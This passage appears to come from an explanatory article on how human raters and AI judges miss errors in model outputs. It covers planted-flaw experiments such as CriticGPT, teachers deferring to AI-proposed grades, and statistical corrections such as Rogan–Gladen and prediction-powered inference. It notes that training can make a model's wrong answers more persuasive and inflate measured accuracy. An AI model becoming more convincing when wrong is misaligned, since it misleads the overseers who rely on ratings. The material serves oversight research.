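Other contractors then listed every fault they could find, with no time limit, and the writer checked whether the planted flaw was on the list. The contractors found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight criticisms written by an AI model. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point rise is about two and a half times its own standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

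Saunders and colleagues needed planted flaws because people who see a list of AI criticisms may accept more of them, valid or not. With a record of each flaw, they could check whether people had found it. The writers also judged 71% of the faults found with AI help to be valid, against 73% without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the others.

Unaided contractors found the planted flaw in 27% of the summaries. Some who missed it found other valid faults and might have rejected the summary for those. The remaining 73% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the false-positive rate than to an estimate of it.

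In the second experiment, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to confirm that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly.

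More contractors from the same pool then reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model the researchers had trained to criticize code, still caught far more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. The comparison was if anything unfair to the AI, since the contractors who inserted the bugs had tried to choose ones that an AI critic would sometimes miss. McAleese's team thinks people did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because some did not know the software libraries and some bugs were hard to spot.

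McAleese and colleagues also looked for naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, people who saw its criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without the criticism, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two percentages cover different sets of answers, since the 24% includes only those in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Some of the reported problems were invented, but the results still show that raters had approved some answers with serious faults.

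### How planted errors differ from natural ones

McAleese's team compared the inserted bugs with bugs in ChatGPT's code that earlier raters had noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. However, the comparison left out natural bugs that everyone had missed, so it can't show whether planted errors are harder to catch than natural ones in general.

The researchers also trained classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the editing left no obvious traces. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the AI critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. But an inserted bug can look natural and still be an unusual type of error. After training mostly on inserted bugs, CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those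 bugs.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also mentions that the inserted bugs could be pointed out in one place, while real mistakes are sometimes spread across an answer. This difference matters for questions about long passages too. A model that has confused two characters may write a consistent argument based on that confusion. If an experimenter changes one sentence in a sound argument, the rest may contradict it, and a rater can notice the contradiction without opening the passage.

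In another test, McAleese's team used errors that ChatGPT had made itself. They ran its solutions to hard programming problems against a set of tests and paired solutions that passed with solutions that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program in each pair and could not run the code. AI criticism did not help them significantly. The different result may not be due to planting, because the problems were harder and the critic was an early version. Still, a method that helps people find planted errors may not help them much with the errors a strong model makes.

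Records of ordinary use contain only natural errors, but they don't reveal the ones nobody caught. OpenAI has described an automated reviewer that comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, its coding agent. The author changes the code after 46% of those comments. The 46% figure measures how useful the comments are, not how many bugs the reviewer missed.

As a remedy, McAleese's team suggests having a model write the errors, as Irons and colleagues later did for their news questions. Another remedy is to have experts check a small random sample of ordinary answers, then compare how often raters approved the errors the experts find with how often they approved the planted ones. If the two rates are close, the experimenter can rely on planted errors more confidently.

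### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

An experimenter can also show two groups the same planted error and change only who is said to have made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed one was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed one was too lenient. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the other half that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

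| | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.4 points from fair | 1.6 points from fair |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.9 points from fair | 1.8 points from fair |

On average, teachers corrected only about half of the harsh error, although the marks on the five answers made the fair grade easy to work out. The averages don't show how many teachers left the grade alone. If every teacher had either kept the harsh grade of 5 or given the fair grade, the averages would mean that 46% kept it when it came from a colleague and 53% when it came from an AI.

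Goulas and colleagues say in their abstract that the error left in a harsh grade was 22% larger when the grade came from an AI. That figure is adjusted for the teachers' age, education, subject, region and other characteristics. The adjusted difference is 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). Without these adjustments, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient grades, the difference was not significant, but its interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the effect could still be as large as the one for harsh grades. In a combined analysis, however, the AI label had a different effect on harsh grades than on lenient ones.

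The explanation for the effect is less convincing. The researchers attribute most of it to teachers who thought the AI more competent and therefore let its harsh grade stand. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader, whether it graded harshly or leniently. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have adjusted the ratings to justify their grades.

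The fair grade was so easy to work out that this experiment tests deference more than the ability to detect errors. Raters who have to search a long passage for the evidence might defer more, though Goulas and colleagues note that uncertainty and time pressure could instead lead people to rely more on their own judgment. The teachers had little at stake, with a charity receiving 50 euro cents for each completed survey.

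### From approval back to correctness

An experimenter who knows both rates can estimate correctness by solving the earlier equation,

approval = true-positive rate × c + false-positive rate × (1 − c),

where c is correctness. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides gives

approval − false-positive rate = c × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate),

and dividing by the last bracket gives

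c = (approval − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example of 200 answers from the beginning, raters approve 69% of all answers, 45% of the wrong ones and 85% of the correct ones. The estimated share of correct answers is (69 − 45) / (85 − 45) = 24/40, or 60%, which is the true figure.

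The correction also works for a model that is right more or less often, as long as the two rates stay the same. If 90% of a model's answers are right, the same raters approve 81% of all its answers, and the correction, (81 − 45)/40, gives 90%. This is why Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges.

It also makes realistic planted errors important. Suppose raters approve 45% of natural errors but 55% of planted ones, because the planted ones are subtler. The estimate for the 200 answers falls to 14/30, or 47%. If raters instead approve only 35% of the planted errors, the estimate rises to 34/50, or 68%.

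### Rates from another model

Suppose a new model is also right 60% of the time, and raters still approve 85% of its right answers, but they approve 65% of its wrong answers instead of 45%. Increases of this size occurred in the 2024 RLHF experiment. The approval rate is then 0.85 × 60% + 0.65 × 40% = 77%. An experimenter who still uses 45% will calculate an accuracy of (77 − 45)/(85 − 45) = 80% and report a 20-point improvement, although accuracy has not changed.

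The uncorrected approval rates would have been less misleading, since they rise by only 8 points, from 69% to 77%. The correction divides those 8 points by 0.4 and turns them into 20. In general, if only the false-positive rate has changed, the mistake in the estimate is

share of wrong answers × change in false-positive rate / difference between the two old rates,

which here is 0.4 × 20 / 0.4 = 20 points. The experimenter therefore has to measure the rates again for each model, and again after each round of training that could make its answers more persuasive.

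Fiedler found the same problem with real AI judges in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He compared two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On biology, one judge's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 38 points for Qwen's answers but by only 9 points for Gemma's. The 9-point gap was too small to rule out that the judge was guessing on Gemma's answers. In one comparison, correcting both models' results with the same rates made the better model look worse, and the resulting interval excluded the true value. The correction worked better on mathematics, where the judges' rates differed less between the two models.

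He recommends reporting the difference between the two rates for each model, with an interval, before applying one correction to several models. This removes much of the saving from sharing a correction, because the experimenter must collect checked answers from every model to find out whether the rates are the same.

### When the two rates are close

The correction divides by the difference between the rates at which raters approve right and wrong answers. If the two rates are equal, the correction cannot work, because the approval rate doesn't depend on how many answers are right. If the rates are close but not equal, the formula gives a result but magnifies sampling errors.

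There are three such errors, one in the approval rate and one in each of the two measured rates. Write a for approval, t for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate. If the three samples are independent, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

√[ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − c)² f(1 − f)/m + c² t(1 − t)/k ] / (t − f),

where n is the number of ordinary answers that raters judge, m the number of known wrong answers, and k the number of known right ones. Take the model that is right 60% of the time, with 1,000 ordinary answers, 100 planted errors and 100 right answers that experts have checked. The square root is about 0.033, and dividing by 0.40 gives 0.082, or 8 points. The 95% interval for correctness runs from 44% to 76%.

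Collecting more ordinary ratings would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the true-positive and false-positive rates. Even with unlimited ordinary ratings, the standard error would still be 7 points. The next table varies the false-positive rate and keeps the sample sizes, the correctness of 60% and the true-positive rate of 85% fixed.

| False-positive rate | Difference between the rates | Effect of a 1-point error in approval | 95% margin for correctness |
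|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 points | 1.3 points | ±8 points |
| 45% | 40 points | 2.5 points | ±16 points |
| 65% | 20 points | 5 points | ±31 points |
| 80% | 5 points | 20 points | more than ±100 points |

A poor estimate is sometimes obvious because it is impossible. If the approval rate is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative share of right answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an example from a test of whether AI systems recommend items that are in a catalog. For one film catalog, the researchers estimated one of the judge's rates from only three labeled examples of items outside the catalog, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

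In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge checked conversations in which AI agents handled transactions for customers, and it flagged nothing in one batch. For that batch, the correction gives zero or a negative number of defects, although people found 23. The paper also warns against measuring a rate on one unit, such as types of defect, and applying it to another, such as single turns in a conversation. Using Saunders's 27% as the rate at which raters reject wrong summaries would be the same mistake, because it counts flaws found, not summaries rejected.

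The correction works better with an accurate judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 recognized 87% of the similar pairs and wrongly matched 3% of the others, a difference of 84 points. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random selection of papers and new values for the two rates, and used the spread of the results as the interval. Like the formula, this method accounts for sampling error but not for any difference in these rates between the labeled pairs and the 65,704 others.

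An experimenter who can pay for 200 expert checks could skip the raters and estimate the model's accuracy from the checks alone. For the 60% model, a random sample of 200 answers gives an estimate with a standard error of 3.5 points, about half the standard error of the correction with 200 checks and unlimited ratings. Lee's team worked out when the correction is the better choice. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers has to be right at least 85% of the time, even when the model gets half its answers right, the case that most favors the correction. None of the seven AI judges they tested on human preferences from Arena met their general condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test. The hurried raters in the QuALITY experiments fell far short of the condition.

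How well the correction works depends on how many of the checked answers are wrong and how many are right. For the 60% model, the best split is about even. For a model that is right 90% of the time, with the same rater error rates, only about 27 of 200 checked answers should be wrong, because an error in the false-positive rate affects only a tenth of the model's answers. An experimenter who wants the false-positive rate for its own sake needs many more wrong answers.

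### Mistakes in the answer key

All of this assumes that the answers labeled wrong are wrong. Suppose the key marks 100 answers as wrong, but 15 of them are right. Raters approve 90% of those 15 and 40% of the 85 wrong ones. On average, they approve 13.5 + 34 = 47.5 of the 100, so the measured false-positive rate is 47.5% instead of 40%.

The better the raters are, the more a flawed key distorts their measured false-positive rate. Raters who never made a mistake would approve only the 15 right answers and appear to have a false-positive rate of 15%. The flawed key makes no difference for raters who approve everything, because their measured rate is 100% either way.

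The mistake also biases the corrected estimate of how many answers are right. If 60% of a model's answers are right and raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, they approve 70% overall. Correcting with the true rates gives (70 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 60%, but using the measured 47.5% as the approval rate for wrong answers gives (70 − 47.5)/(90 − 47.5), or about 53%. If the key instead marks wrong answers as right, the measured true-positive rate is too low.

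An expert can remove most of this error by rechecking only the answers that the key calls wrong and raters approved. In the example, this would identify the 13.5 right answers among them and leave 34 approvals out of 86.5, or 39%. The expert should not see the raters' verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, people labeled items on a form that displayed the AI judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases the labels toward that verdict.

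Planted errors avoid most of the problem, since the experimenter knows where each mistake is. But a change meant as an error may be harmless. If 15 out of 100 are harmless, the measured rate will be off by the same 7.5 points.

### Combining expert checks with cheap verdicts

Newer methods start from a random sample of the model's own answers. Experts check the sample, while raters or an AI judge give verdicts on every answer, including those in the sample. In prediction-powered inference, the experimenter calculates

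correctness = approval among all answers + (correctness − approval) in the checked sample.

Raters approve 77% of all the answers from the more convincing model above. Suppose they also approve 77% of a typical sample, and experts find that only 60% of that sample is right. The experimenter subtracts the 17-point gap from the overall approval rate and estimates that 60% of all the answers are right. This correction doesn't need a separate false-positive rate, because the gap already reflects how convincing this model's wrong answers are.

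The raters' verdicts help by showing whether the sample was typical. Suppose experts find that 58% of the original model's sampled answers are right, and raters approve 66% of the sample but 69% of all the answers. The sample was probably a little worse than the rest, so the method adds the 3-point difference and estimates 61%. A refinement, PPI++, adds only part of the difference, depending on how closely the verdicts match the truth. For raters who approve 85% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, the best fraction to add is about 0.45 when verdicts far outnumber expert checks, and the estimate is 59%.

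This weight matters when raters are weak. With 200 expert checks and unlimited ratings from weak raters, the standard error is 3.1 points at the best weight and 3.6 points at full weight. The expert checks alone give 3.5 points, so ignoring these raters would be better than giving their ratings full weight. The next table shows how many expert checks it would take, without any ratings, to match the precision of 200 checks combined with unlimited ratings at the best weight, for a model that is right 60% of the time.

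| Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | 200 checks are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 65% | 211 |
| 85% | 45% | 244 |
| 95% | 5% | about 1,020 |

The value of cheap verdicts therefore depends on their accuracy, and they are nearly worthless if the raters often approve the model's wrong answers. When raters approve wrong answers almost as often as correct ones, PPI++ remains more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction because it gives the verdicts less weight and relies on the experts.

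*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related estimator. It replaces each verdict with the chance that an answer with that verdict is right, which the experimenter estimates from the checked sample. In the 200-answer example, the chance is 74% for an approved answer and 29% for a rejected one. The estimator averages these chances over all the answers and then adjusts for any remaining error in the sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares both methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction and finds them more precise for yes-or-no verdicts.

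Lee's team points out that these methods have a weakness, which is that the checked sample has to come from the same mixture of right and wrong answers as the rest. The table shows what happens if experts have checked only the original model's answers, where approval exceeded correctness by 9 points, and the experimenter reuses the results for two new models.

| New model | True correctness | Approval | Rogan–Gladen with the old rates | Approval minus the old 9 points |
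|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right more often, same rates | 90% | 81% | 90% | 72% |
| Equally accurate, more convincing when wrong | 60% | 77% | 80% | 68% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the first model's accuracy exactly, but its estimate for the second is worse than the uncorrected approval rate. Prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates for both. Checking a new random sample of answers from each model fixes both methods and also gives a direct estimate of the false-positive rate on natural errors. Among 200 checked answers, about 80 will be wrong if the model is right 60% of the time, but only about ten if it is right 95% of the time. With ten wrong answers, the false-positive rate has a margin of error of around 30 percentage points. For a model that accurate, planted errors may be the only practical way to get enough wrong answers, even if they differ from the model's own mistakes.
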